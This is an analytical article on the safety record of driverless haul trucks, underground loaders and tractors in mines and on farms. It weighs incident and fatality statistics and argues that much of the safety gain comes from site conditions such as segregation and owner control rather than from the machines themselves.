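# What the safety record of autonomous machines in mines and on farms shows about deploying autonomy elsewhere

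## What is controlled-site autonomy, and how does it work?

Controlled-site autonomy is the use of driverless machines on land where one owner decides who enters, what to build and which rules apply. Most of it happens in open-pit mines. Mining companies in Chile and Australia put the first commercial driverless haul trucks to work in 2008, after development that began in the mid-1990s, and mines now also run driverless drills, underground loaders and a few bulldozers. Some farmers use driverless tractors. The trucks have a good reported safety record. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a study for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) judged their collision risk to be about a tenth that of driven trucks. How far such a result applies elsewhere depends on which parts of the work the machine handles and which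 are handled by the way the site is built and run.

A machine is in autonomous mode when it performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without operator interaction, although a person may still give it a destination. This definition is from the New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), which takes it from ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Under this definition, a truck that someone steers by joystick from an office is remote-controlled, not autonomous.

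### One truck, one load

An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless mine trucks and the maps, radio network, traffic software and control room that direct them. The load cycle starts from a map of the haul roads, loading areas, dumps and refuelling bays, which mine staff survey and each truck's control system stores, according to *What is a FrontRunner AHS truck, and how do they operate?*, by the system's Japanese manufacturer, Komatsu. The truck finds its place on the map with precision GPS. It also carries a set of gyroscopes, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018), which draws on a journalist's visit to Komatsu's Arizona test site.

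A fleet-management program called Dispatch then tracks every machine and the current loading and dumping points, and assigns the work. A second program, FrontRunner, guides the trucks along their routes and keeps them clear of one another. An empty truck drives to a shovel or front-end loader, which a person usually still operates from the cab. The operator marks the loading position on a touch screen, calls the truck in, fills it and releases it. The truck dumps its load at a crusher or waste dump and starts its next assignment.

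Traffic software handles much of what a driver would do by sight on a public road. It reserves a stretch of road ahead of each truck, called the permission line, and displays it to nearby drivers. If a human-driven vehicle enters the permission line, the truck brakes. The software also draws a "safety envelope" around every machine and issues a warning when two envelopes overlap.

Sensors on the truck detect obstacles the software has no record of, such as a fallen rock or an animal. Komatsu uses radar and lasers, while Caterpillar relies on lidar, a laser scanner. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes 64 lasers on a head that turns 600 times a minute. The lasers fire more than a million times a second, and their reflections form a cloud of points where the beams hit something solid. When the sensors detect an obstacle, the truck can slow down, stop or sound its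 horn.

Sensors cannot prevent every collision. Staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the trucks' obstacle detection works badly in reverse. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a truck that was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected a water cart in its path and could not stop before the two collided. The truck was beginning a turning loop that existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. Controlled-site autonomy therefore depends on people keeping the stored map and the real road in agreement.

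People also work in the control room. One controller looks after about 25 trucks on average, according to a controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, while Komatsu's staff told Equipment World that a good one can manage up to 30. The control room can be very far from the pit, as at Rio Tinto, whose operations centre in Perth is about 1,500 kilometres from its mines. A controller at that distance cannot see directly whether a road is wet, and depends on people in the pit to report it in time to slow the trucks.

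All of this runs over radio. According to Cisco, which sells network equipment to mines, the emergency stop engages if a truck loses its link to the fixed part of the safety system. The truck then makes a safe stop, meaning that it enters a state, usually standing still, in which it can wait without causing further harm. A truck on a private haul road can nearly always do this.

A stopped autonomous truck is safe to approach only in its "suspended" state. In "exception mode", the truck pauses and moves again by itself once the cause of the pause clears. From a few metres away, the visible difference between the two states is a set of indicator lights. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, then Western Australia's mining regulator, describes two trucks that stopped in exception mode after a communications trailer failed. The trucks were still in contact, but other vehicles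 nearby were not, and the system was holding the trucks back with a projected "safety bubble". When staff deactivated the last vehicle that was out of contact, the trucks drove off just as two operators were about to climb aboard.

### Drivers in the same pit

People still have to enter a mine after its trucks become driverless. The NSW Resources Regulator lists inspectors, mechanics, road-maintenance crews, drivers changing shift on manual machines, and operators of service vehicles. ISO 17757 therefore provides for an "autonomous operating zone", a designated area where machines may run in autonomous mode and people's access is controlled.

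To enter an area where autonomous trucks operate, people usually need a site-aware vehicle, a driven vehicle that broadcasts its position to the autonomous system and shows its driver the trucks' planned paths. Komatsu's display shows these paths as bold coloured lines extending from each truck across an outline of the pit. Every site-aware vehicle also has an emergency button that stops all the autonomous trucks at once, whereas motorists on public roads have no way to stop the other cars. The driver must read the screen correctly, often at night and while driving.

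Vehicles without this equipment and people without the training need an escort. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, then the state's regulator, includes escorted trips among the risks that a mine should assess. It also advises mines to consider separate roads for light vehicles.

Other areas stay closed while the machines are running. At the Finsch diamond mine in South Africa, where automated trucks and semi-autonomous loaders were working underground by 2006, an access control system kept unauthorised people out of the production area. The barrier can be a chain and a sign, a light curtain, or a geofence (a boundary that exists only in software).

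Most early adopters kept human-driven haul trucks apart from driverless ones, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that more recent installations mix them. At one such mine, the software handles human-driven trucks as though they were autonomous. This mixing will make newer mines a better guide to less orderly places, if someone publishes their results.

### A tractor in a field

A driverless tractor works with much less support. The farmer sets the field's boundary, and the tractor uses satellite positioning to follow planned passes inside it and cameras to detect obstacles. The farmer supervises remotely, typically on a phone or tablet and often while doing another job, and decides what to do when the tractor stops for an obstacle.

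A farm normally has no control room with a full-time controller, and no traffic software that reserves ground for one machine at a time. A neighbour's child or a walker on a footpath carries no transmitter, so cameras have to do the work that gates, radio and training do in a mine. Farming has still borrowed written safeguards from mining. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), written with the machinery trade, acknowledges the 2015 mining code as a source. We need the farm evidence to judge whether the borrowed safeguards protect people as well on a farm.

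### The operational design domain

An autonomous system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as place, weather, traffic and speed, in which it is designed to operate. The term comes from road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined it in J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation, and the British Standards Institution turned it into a detailed checklist, PAS 1883, in 2020. The checklist's three main headings are scenery, such as lanes and junctions; environmental conditions, which include dust and radio connectivity as well as weather; and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the vehicle itself. A developer ticks what the system may encounter, and anything left unticked is outside the domain.

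Mining's own standard, ISO 17757:2019, has no equivalent. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues (2022) reviewed it clause by clause in *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining*. They found that it requires a description of the operating environment before navigation is designed, tasks are planned or risk is assessed, but does not specify concretely how to write one. Each mine and supplier must therefore work out the relevant conditions alone and may miss something essential.

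The researchers then adapted the British road checklist, adding items such as access barriers, passing places, electricity supply and tunnel lighting, and had an industrial partner complete it for a planned haulage tunnel. The exercise raised questions the partner had not yet answered, including how many machines could fit in a passing place and how a machine would detect a geofence. One tunnel is weak evidence that the checklist improves safety, but anyone can confirm the gap in the standard by reading its text. Because of that gap, a mine may build up an excellent record with no common written form for describing the conditions that produced it, which leaves outsiders with little basis for judging whether another site is similar enough.

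### Three site conditions

Three features of these sites recur throughout the comparison with farms, roads and software.

A *narrow operating domain* is an operational design domain with few kinds of place, traffic and task. The planned tunnel, for example, has a single lane, so its machines don't need to be able to change lanes, and nobody has to test whether they do it safely.

*Segregation* means keeping people and driven vehicles out of the space where autonomous machines move. The locked production area at Finsch is almost completely segregated. A separate road for light vehicles is a less strict form of segregation. Where a mine does not segregate traffic, it relies on site-aware vehicles instead.

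*Owner control* is one party's power to change the environment, train and exclude people, and stop the work. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp in a Western Australian pit and one of its tyres exploded. After an emergency call, the mine stopped every autonomous truck on the site, set up a 400-metre exclusion zone and evacuated the area, all without needing anyone else's consent. Owner control also applies to routine operations. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code last updated in August 2026, leaves the business running the mine to develop the traffic plan and define the standards for its haul roads.

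The conditions overlap, and owner control probably matters most because an owner can use it to create the other two. But a site can meet one condition without meeting another. For example, a farmer may own a field outright and have no practical way to keep people off it.

### How many trucks there are

In 2022, the last year with a solid world total, 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were in operation, 39% more than a year earlier. Australia had 706 of them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite these figures from a market research firm, and also cite a forecast of more than 1,800 trucks by the end of 2025. In undated slides, McNinch, an engineer at NIOSH, put the number above 2,000, or about 3.5% of all active haul trucks.

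Suppliers' own counts for 2026 are higher and less consistent. Komatsu had 130 trucks under its system in 2018 and more than 900 by October 2025, according to its *Loading and haulage solutions*. It commissioned its 1,000th very large truck in April 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026). Rollins, in the mining magazine Skillings, gives nearly 700 for Caterpillar and, for the Chinese company CiDi, more than 1,900 trucks shipped to almost 40 mines by June 2026. Nordqvist gives a lower figure for CiDi a month later, just over 1,700 vehicles on about 30 sites, perhaps because it counts the working fleet rather than cumulative shipments. Rollins warns against adding up the suppliers' totals, since they may not measure the same thing.

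Even so, the use of driverless trucks is clearly growing. One Chinese supplier has now shipped more of them than the whole world was running in 2022, and roughly 10% of China's mining trucks have no driver, according to a Reuters report that Nordqvist cites. CiDi says that one person can monitor around 100 of its trucks, four times the Australian average above. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally but could obtain detailed incident descriptions only from Australian jurisdictions, so much of the recent growth has taken place where outsiders have the least information about safety.

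### Two readings of the record

The good record of these trucks supports two different conclusions. One is that autonomous systems have matured and people should be readier to trust them in other settings, because they do not tire or lose concentration and their sensors and software improve with use. Caterpillar offers some evidence for this. Its trucks once stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust and, by the company's account, no longer even slow down for it, an improvement that came from the trucks rather than from fences or traffic plans.

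The other conclusion is that the record mainly shows how much a narrow operating domain, segregation and owner control can do to make a truck safe. Comments from Komatsu, which sells the trucks, lend this some support. Its officials were reluctant to tell Equipment World what their success meant for autonomy in general, and pointed to difficulties on public roads that are absent or easier to manage in mines. The NSW Resources Regulator (2025) includes both the site and the machine in its critical controls against collisions involving autonomous equipment, listing mine design and segregation alongside collision avoidance and fit-for-purpose autonomous systems.

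If the machines themselves account for most of the safety record, they should keep most of their advantage over human drivers as the site conditions weaken, first in mixed fleets, then on farms, and then on public roads. If the site conditions account for most of it, that advantage should shrink as each condition disappears. The mines' record could then give very little reason to expect similar safety from an AI agent (a system built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools) unless someone rebuilt those conditions around it.

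## How does the record of driverless haul trucks compare with that of driven ones?

Every published comparison favours driverless haul trucks, by about 10% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from people choosing to count different things. Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a death to a driverless haul truck, although nobody outside the industry has checked most of the world's fleet.

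### 998 incidents at one mine

The most detailed comparison is *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022). It covers one Western Australian mine over the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from driven to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar. Pascoe works in the state's mining industry and has helped to run an autonomous haulage system. The research also produced a doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), whose abstract describes it as the first evaluation of its kind.

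The researchers exported the mine's incident reports, read 1,223 of them and kept the 998 that involved a haul truck. Driven trucks accounted for 566 and driverless trucks for 432. Driven trucks had 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks had 866, about 10% fewer. These figures imply about 585,000 driven hours and 499,000 driverless hours. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the driverless rate to the driven rate is 0.79 to 1.01, so chance could just about explain the whole difference.

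But the totals combine very different events. The table below groups the incident types that Pascoe and colleagues list, and shows each count divided by the implied hours.

| Type of incident | Driven trucks: number (per million hours) | Driverless trucks: number (per million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact with another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
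| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 (127) | 0 (0) |
| Truck leaves its assigned lane | not listed | 190 (381) |
| Software detects a possible collision | not listed | 135 (271) |
| Everything else | 221 (378) | 71 (142) |
| All incidents | 566 (968) | 432 (866) |

Injuries fell the most, and the obvious reason is that a driverless truck has no driver to hurt. Drivers mostly injured their backs, shoulders and necks, from heavy loading, rough roads and long periods of sitting. Excluding injuries, driverless trucks had a higher incident rate, at 860 per million hours against 735 for driven ones.

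That reversal is not good evidence that the driverless trucks were more dangerous. Three-quarters of their incidents were lane breaches or predicted collisions, which the driven trucks' list does not include. A driven truck has no assigned lane in the software, so a driver who drifts wide and corrects probably leaves no entry in the log. Rates of contact with other machines are fairer to compare, because someone is likely to notice a dented truck whether or not it has a driver. The driverless trucks' contact rate was 71% lower. However, many of these contacts were excavators striking a truck's tray during loading, and few necessarily endangered anyone's life.

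Pascoe and colleagues also knew of some haul truck incidents that they could not find by searching the log's health and safety categories. Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as "financial", presumably because a damaged truck with nobody in it looked like a cost and not a hazard. The researchers widened their search to include these. Counting only "safety" incidents at such a mine will make its driverless trucks look better than they were.

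The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers one product at one mine, the researchers had to interpret brief descriptions, and some incidents may not have been logged. The counts also give a scraped road divider the same weight as a collision between two trucks.

### The fall from 590 to 51

Haight and Burgess-Limerick took a much more dramatic result from the same study, a fall from 590 incidents per million hours to 51. McNinch repeats these numbers as evidence that automation can greatly improve safety. A University of Queensland white paper, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), cites the same drop of more than 90% as an example of the "markedly lower" collision risk of autonomous trucks. All three rely on one chart, which tracks the mine's driven and driverless trucks together from year to year and does not compare the two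 kinds.

The chart also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Its yearly rates are 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 for the whole period, and an average cannot be higher than every value in it. The 921 agrees with the incident tables, which show 998 incidents in about 1.08 million hours, or 921 per million hours, so the error is more likely to be in the yearly rates.

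The final value, 51, looks especially doubtful. According to the caption of another chart in the paper, driverless incidents increased while driven ones declined. If driverless incidents peaked in the last year, that year had at least a fifth of the 432, or about 86. At 51 per million hours, 86 incidents would require 1.7 million truck hours, more than all the trucks in the study drove in five years.

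Truck hours for each year might reconcile the two sets of figures, but the paper does not include them. The 968 and 866 at least fit the published counts, so they are the better figures to use, and the 90% fall is not safe to quote as an effect of automation.

### Figures from Rio Tinto and BHP

Rio Tinto's comparison uses near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The company gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick its rates of near-miss collisions involving trucks. Surface mines with autonomous haulage had about 0.27 per million truck hours, about a tenth of the 2.76 at mines with driven trucks.

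Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the two groups of mines may differ in ways other than automation. About half of Rio Tinto's surface sites had autonomous haulage, and most of those were in Australia. In the company's Western Australian iron ore business, 82% of the trucks were driverless. The comparison may therefore be largely between Australian iron ore mines and the company's mines in other countries. A comparison within Western Australia would be better, but the chance to make one is disappearing because, according to Nordqvist, about 90% of the company's trucks there were autonomous by July 2026.

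The rates are also extremely low, so the definition of a near miss matters a great deal. At Jimblebar the software detected 271 possible collisions per million driverless hours, about a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate of 0.27 per million hours. Rio Tinto presumably counts only a small set of serious events. At its rate, a fleet of 300 trucks each working 6,000 hours a year would record about one near miss every two years. The figure may be based on only a handful of cases, and nobody can calculate a confidence interval without knowing how many.

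Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison, perhaps in the driven trucks' favour. Drivers can choose not to report a near miss, while a driverless truck records its own journey. In January 2018, staff at a Western Australian mine learned from a driverless truck's replay that a light vehicle had passed less than 10 metres in front of it. The light vehicle's driver had told nobody. If mines with driven trucks miss more of these near misses, the true gap is wider than tenfold.

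BHP claims that its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without autonomous trucks. Brandon Craig, then head of the company's Western Australian iron ore business, gave the figure in a 2022 briefing to investors and analysts. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports that he was explaining why BHP planned to automate about 85% of its ore haulage in Western Australia. He therefore had a reason to present the technology favourably, and his reported remarks don't include the number of incidents or the hours the trucks operated.

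BHP's mines also differ in age. Jimblebar began operating in 2013, whereas Yandi, another BHP mine in the same region, was so near the end of its life that the company did not plan to automate it. A new mine can have wider roads and better junctions than an old one, whether or not its trucks are driverless. Outsiders also cannot tell whether BHP's count includes collisions that staff at Jimblebar recorded as financial.

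The claim is still believable. The 71% difference in contacts with other machines comes from comparing driven and driverless trucks at the same mine, so it doesn't depend on comparing old sites with new ones. It is also close to BHP's figure. The two results are not independent, because both use Jimblebar's driverless trucks, but they at least point to a large reduction in physical contact.

BHP also reported a 65% fall in events that could have killed someone across its whole Western Australian iron ore business between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. It attributed the fall partly to technology and automation. Many of the trucks there still had drivers during those years, and it was also running an anti-collision programme for its other mobile equipment, so the fall cannot be credited to driverless trucks alone.

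Nobody seems to have published a newer independent comparison. The material from 2025 and 2026 is mostly trade articles that assert a good record without giving rates for both kinds of truck.

### Where the incident reports come from

The public sees only a small part of what mines record, even in Australia, the only country from which Haight and Burgess-Limerick obtained detailed incident descriptions. In Western Australia's regulatory database, they found 61 incidents involving automated mining equipment between January 2010 and May 2021, of which 53 involved haul trucks and eight involved drill rigs. Pascoe and colleagues found 432 driverless truck incidents at one mine in the same state in less than half that time. Even if all 53 public summaries had come from that mine during those years, they would leave out almost nine in ten of its incidents. Most of the missing incidents were probably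 too minor to require reporting, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

The United States has a much larger database, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no cases in it involving automated mining equipment. They obtained 91,957 records of injuries and near misses for 2010 to 2020 from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mining regulator. A word search picked out 2,018 cases in which someone was using a machine, and 76 of those seemed to involve automation. When they read the 76, they found automated palletisers, doors and conveyors, and one welder with an automatic face shield.

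This absence is evidence of safety only if American mines were running many driverless trucks at the time, and most of the growth in their use in those years took place elsewhere. The word search would also have missed a collision if the supervisor who described it didn't mention that the truck had no driver.

US data should become more useful as the country's driverless fleet grows. Komatsu's 1,000th very large autonomous truck went to Nevada Gold Mines, and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan has converted a fleet of 33 trucks to autonomous operation at its Bagdad mine in Arizona, according to Pitts (2026).

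The largest gap in the record is now China, from which Haight and Burgess-Limerick could obtain no detailed incident descriptions. The market research firm GlobalData was tracking 5,684 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026). Two years earlier it had counted 2,080, with only 562 in China, according to the trade site Mining Technology. These totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks that may still have drivers, so they overstate the number running without drivers. China nevertheless accounts for about 90% of the growth over those two years.

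### Has a driverless truck killed anyone?

The people who say that no autonomous haul truck has killed anyone mostly work in or write for the industry. Minermundo's blog post *Autonomous Haulage in 2026* (2026) says that autonomous truck operations have caused no deaths in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron ore region, since they began, but cites no source. OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), on a trade site, claims that in millions of operating hours nobody has attributed even a lost-time injury (one that keeps a worker off the job) to an autonomous vehicle.

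OpenAutonomy also repeats Caterpillar's claim that a fleet of more than 550 trucks travelled 90 million miles with no lost-time injuries. Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022), a September press release, gives the same fleet size, so the claim may be several years out of date. No outside body appears to have audited it.

Injury counts also depend on which injuries a company attributes to autonomy. Pascoe and colleagues list three injuries to people attending to driverless trucks at Jimblebar. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, another was injured during testing when a truck's retarder (a kind of brake) came on instantly, and a third put a hand into a spinning lidar scanner that seemed to be still. The paper does not record whether any of them missed work. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether the refuelling injury had anything to do with autonomy.

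The best outside check is the search by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who found no deaths in the 53 Western Australian truck incidents. The search covered only that state and ended in May 2021. In seven of the incidents, though, a driven vehicle entered an autonomous truck's reserved path and the two collided, so someone could have been killed.

### Deaths involving driven trucks

People still die in accidents involving driven haul trucks, including two in July 2026. One was a driver at Freeport-McMoRan's Morenci copper mine in Arizona, who died on 6 July after colliding with another haul truck. It was the sixteenth US mining death of the year and the fourth classified as powered haulage, according to MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026). The alert does not state whether the other truck had a driver, and MSHA's findings were still preliminary in August (Occupational Health & Safety, *MSHA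 Issues Alerts Following Two Fatal Mining Incidents in July*, 2026).

On 24 July, a driven haul truck and a light vehicle collided on a haul road at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The light vehicle's passenger died and its driver went to hospital, while the truck driver was unhurt. The state regulator, Resources Safety & Health Queensland, gave these details in its alert *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). Early reports, carried in Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026), were that the truck had reversed over the vehicle, but the regulator was still confirming what happened.

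The two deaths are not much evidence that driverless trucks are safer, because most haul trucks have drivers. McNinch put the driverless share of the world's active haul trucks at about 3.5%. If both kinds of truck were equally deadly, the chance that two randomly chosen haul truck deaths both involved driven trucks would be 93%. With a driverless share of 10%, roughly the share implied by GlobalData's latest count, the chance would still be 81%.

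The person killed at Morenci was the truck's driver, so a driverless truck would have avoided that death. At Peak Downs the victim was in another vehicle, which a driverless truck on the same road could also have hit. Removing drivers protects them, but the safety of other people in the pit still depends on the truck and the site.

For a longer baseline, NIOSH's *Haul truck safety research* (2022) counts 54 fatal incidents involving haul trucks at US surface mines between 2005 and 2021, or about three a year. Pascoe and colleagues cite an official count of five in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Neither count includes the hours the trucks worked, so comparing their death rates with those of driverless trucks requires estimating those hours.

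### What zero deaths can prove

A record of no deaths is more informative when it covers more exposure, meaning activity during which harm could have occurred. Suppose that fatal incidents happen at random at a constant rate *r* per truck hour. The probability of none in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is almost exactly 3. So after *N* hours with no deaths, 3/*N* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, the true rate behind Caterpillar's claim could be as high as one lost-time injury per 30 million miles.

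To apply the rule to deaths, we need an estimate of *N*. BHP reports that its autonomous trucks are available for work 89% of the time, so each can run for at most about 7,800 hours a year. Minermundo's figure of 22 to 23 running hours a day is above that limit. Trucks also spend time queuing and refuelling, so 6,000 hours a year is a reasonable round number.

The world had 1,070 autonomous trucks in 2022, 2,080 in mid-2024 and 5,684 in mid-2026. The fleet grew by 39% in 2022. If it grew at the same rate in earlier years, and steadily between the three counts, the trucks have worked for about 14,000 truck-years, or a little over 80 million hours. The same method gives about 35 million hours for Australia, and about 10 million for the period up to May 2021 that Haight and Burgess-Limerick could check.

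The rate for driven trucks is harder to estimate. The Western Australian count is the better starting point, since most of the checked driverless hours come from the same state. If the state had 1,000 haul trucks between 2000 and 2012, each also working 6,000 hours a year, they worked 78 million hours in total. Five fatal incidents in that time is one per 16 million hours, or 0.064 per million. The fleet size is an assumption, not a published figure.

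| Driverless record | Estimated truck hours | 95% upper bound, fatal incidents per million hours | Fatal incidents expected at the assumed driven rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia to May 2021, searched by Haight and Burgess-Limerick | 10 million | 0.30 | 0.6 | 53% |
| Australia to July 2026, no known outside check of the whole period | 35 million | 0.09 | 2.2 | 11% |
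| World to July 2026, no known outside check | 80 million | 0.04 | 5.1 | 0.6% |

The part of the record that outsiders have checked is therefore very weak evidence about deaths. Even if driverless trucks were as deadly as driven ones, there would have been a slightly better than even chance of no deaths in those 10 million hours. Australia's longer record is more encouraging, but the same assumption gives an 11% chance of no deaths, which is too high to rule out luck. Only the worldwide record is long enough to be strong evidence of a lower death rate, but the claim of zero deaths has the least support there.

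Even the worldwide result depends on the assumed death rate for driven trucks. If Western Australia had 2,000 haul trucks instead of 1,000, that rate would halve, and the chance of driverless trucks causing no deaths worldwide at that rate would rise from 0.6% to 8%. Counting trucks that are only "autonomous-ready" weakens the result further, because it adds hours to the estimate when no truck was running driverless.

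A single unreported death would also raise the upper bound from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*. Over 80 million hours, that is 0.059 deaths per million hours, almost the assumed rate for driven trucks. About a third of the estimated hours come from China, where a fatal mine accident could have occurred without reaching the trade press.

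## How much of the gain comes from the site rather than the machine?

A mine that automates its trucks usually makes four changes at once. It puts fewer people near the trucks, simplifies the traffic, redesigns roads and rules to suit the new system, and replaces human drivers with machines that drive more consistently. All four should reduce harm, but only the last depends on how well the machine drives. Published comparisons measure the combined effect, but other evidence gives a rough idea of what each change contributes. It suggests that most of the fall in injuries would have happened even if the trucks drove no better than people.

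### Fewer people within reach

Imagine a mine with ten collisions per million truck hours. Half are between two trucks and half are between a truck and a light vehicle, and every driven vehicle has one occupant. Each collision involves two people, so 20 people are exposed per million hours. Now suppose the trucks become driverless and collide as often as before. A collision between two trucks then involves nobody, and a collision with a light vehicle involves one person, so the number of people exposed falls from 20 to 5 with no improvement in driving.

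| Imaginary mine, per million truck hours | People in truck–truck collisions | People in truck–light vehicle collisions | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven trucks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Driven trucks, half as many collisions | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Driverless trucks, same number of collisions | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Driverless trucks, half as many collisions | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Driverless trucks, light vehicles on entirely separate roads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

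Removing the drivers divides exposure by four, and halving the collisions through better driving divides it by two, whichever comes first. The better driving spares ten people if the trucks still have drivers, but only 2.5 if they don't, so giving the driving a fixed share of the credit is misleading.

The result also depends on what share of the collisions are between two trucks. If that share is *s*, removing the truck drivers leaves (1 − *s*)/2 of the original exposure. Even if every collision involved a light vehicle, the number of people exposed would halve.

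Deaths could fall much less than exposure, because a haul truck protects its driver far better than a light vehicle protects its occupants. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision kills 1% of the truck drivers involved and 20% of the light vehicle occupants. The imaginary mine would then expect 1.15 deaths per million hours with driven trucks and 1.00 with driverless ones. That is a fall of only 13%, because most of the expected deaths with driven trucks are among light vehicle occupants.

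Most fatal haul truck accidents happen when the truck hits something in its surroundings or goes over an edge. *Why Do Haul Truck Fatal Accidents Keep Occurring?*, by Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues, examined 91 fatal accidents at US mines from 2005 to 2018 and found that 54% happened this way. Two vehicles collided in only 9%, and a vehicle struck a person in 15%. The paper covers more accidents than the 54 that NIOSH counted over a similar period, probably because it includes water trucks, service trucks and customers' vehicles.

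In most accidents in the largest group, the person who died was presumably the driver. These deaths would not occur with driverless trucks, even if the trucks went over edges just as often. This is the best evidence that removing drivers saves lives by itself, and it suggests that doing so could have prevented the deaths in about half of the fatal accidents. Remote-controlled trucks would save the same drivers, so the benefit doesn't show that software can drive.

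### Underground loaders

Underground loaders are the clearest case of segregation. These low machines scoop up broken rock, carry it along a tunnel and tip it out. More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006. An operator in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to autonomous mode. The loader drives itself to the dump point, tips out its load and returns to the next loading point.

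Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders. They think this is at least partly because mines keep all other equipment and everyone on foot out of the area where the loaders work. A loader in an empty tunnel can misjudge a corner without hurting anyone, so the lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of how well it drives.

A barrier at the entrance to a closed area does not protect people who are already inside. Some closed areas contain several working faces (the rock surfaces being mined), and Haight and Burgess-Limerick learned of incidents in which someone activated automated equipment while people were still at another face in the same area. Segregation therefore requires a reliable way to confirm that everyone has left, as well as a way to stop people entering.

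"No reports of injuries" is also weaker evidence than a measured injury rate. Haight and Burgess-Limerick don't give the loaders' operating hours, so their finding doesn't set an upper limit on the injury rate. Many of the loaders work outside Australia, where their search could more easily have missed injuries.

The Northparkes mine in Australia provides limited evidence of how much of the gain comes from the machine. Its loaders were hitting tunnel walls while operators filled the buckets by remote control. The operators suggested using the laser scanners, already fitted for autonomous navigation, to show how close the walls were. The system also began to brake automatically when necessary. These changes made the loaders better at avoiding walls, which protected the equipment. People were already protected because they were kept away from the loaders.

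Segregating people from the loaders at Northparkes affected many other jobs in the mine, because nobody could enter or pass through a section while the loaders were working there. An owner can decide that the extra production is worth the inconvenience and reorganise everyone's work around the restriction.

### Simpler traffic

Human-driven trucks at Jimblebar worked under complicated priority rules. Water carts had to give way to haul trucks. Haul trucks had to give way to a grader, the machine that smooths the road, but only while it was working, which drivers had to judge by whether its blade was on the ground. Drivers also needed permission by radio before overtaking.

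Driverless trucks use permission lines instead of these judgements, and their failures to give way to each other fell to zero. Encounters with human-driven machines remained more complicated. Pascoe and colleagues link 66 of the 432 driverless-truck incidents to clean-up machines, mostly bulldozers tidying the ground around an excavator. The software could switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, which surprised bulldozer operators who weren't watching their screens.

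The contrast helps isolate the effect of traffic control because the same trucks, with the same sensors, took part in both kinds of encounter. They did better when software directed both vehicles. The comparison is imperfect because the driverless count includes software warnings about collisions that never happened.

It is debatable whether this gain comes from the machine or the site. The traffic software comes with the trucks, but it works only because the owner can put a transmitter in every vehicle and make everyone obey the permission lines. Driven trucks can also benefit from the software, and one mixed fleet already uses it for both driven and autonomous trucks, so a mine could simplify much of its traffic without removing any drivers.

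### What the owner can change

The 2015 code of practice from the Western Australian Department of Mines and Petroleum shows how much else an owner can do. A working group of mine operators, equipment manufacturers and department staff wrote it for all the state's mines except underground coal mines. Companies may meet their legal duties without following the code if their alternative is at least as safe, but a court can use the code as evidence of what is known about a hazard.

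A company proposing an autonomous mine must first send the regulator a project management plan covering the system's limitations, where it will run, its layers of protection, staff training and emergency response. The regulator treats automating an existing mine as a substantial change, so the company must amend its plan.

The code ranks safety measures by how completely they deal with a risk. The preferred measures avoid the danger or remove its source, for example by stopping work in bad weather or giving people another route around the machines. The owner can also change the trucks' route or lower their speed. Systems that enter a safe state when they fail are in a lower category, for measures that limit harm after something has gone wrong.

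Mine planners play a large part in keeping people away from autonomous trucks. Under the code, they should consider where to put fuel bays, workshops and meal rooms, because each of these gives people a reason to cross the trucks' paths. The code describes automation systems as intrinsically safe by design, but concludes that planners can best reduce the remaining risk by "minimising interactions with autonomous equipment". This supports the view that the gain comes from the site, though it is the judgement of experienced people rather than a measurement.

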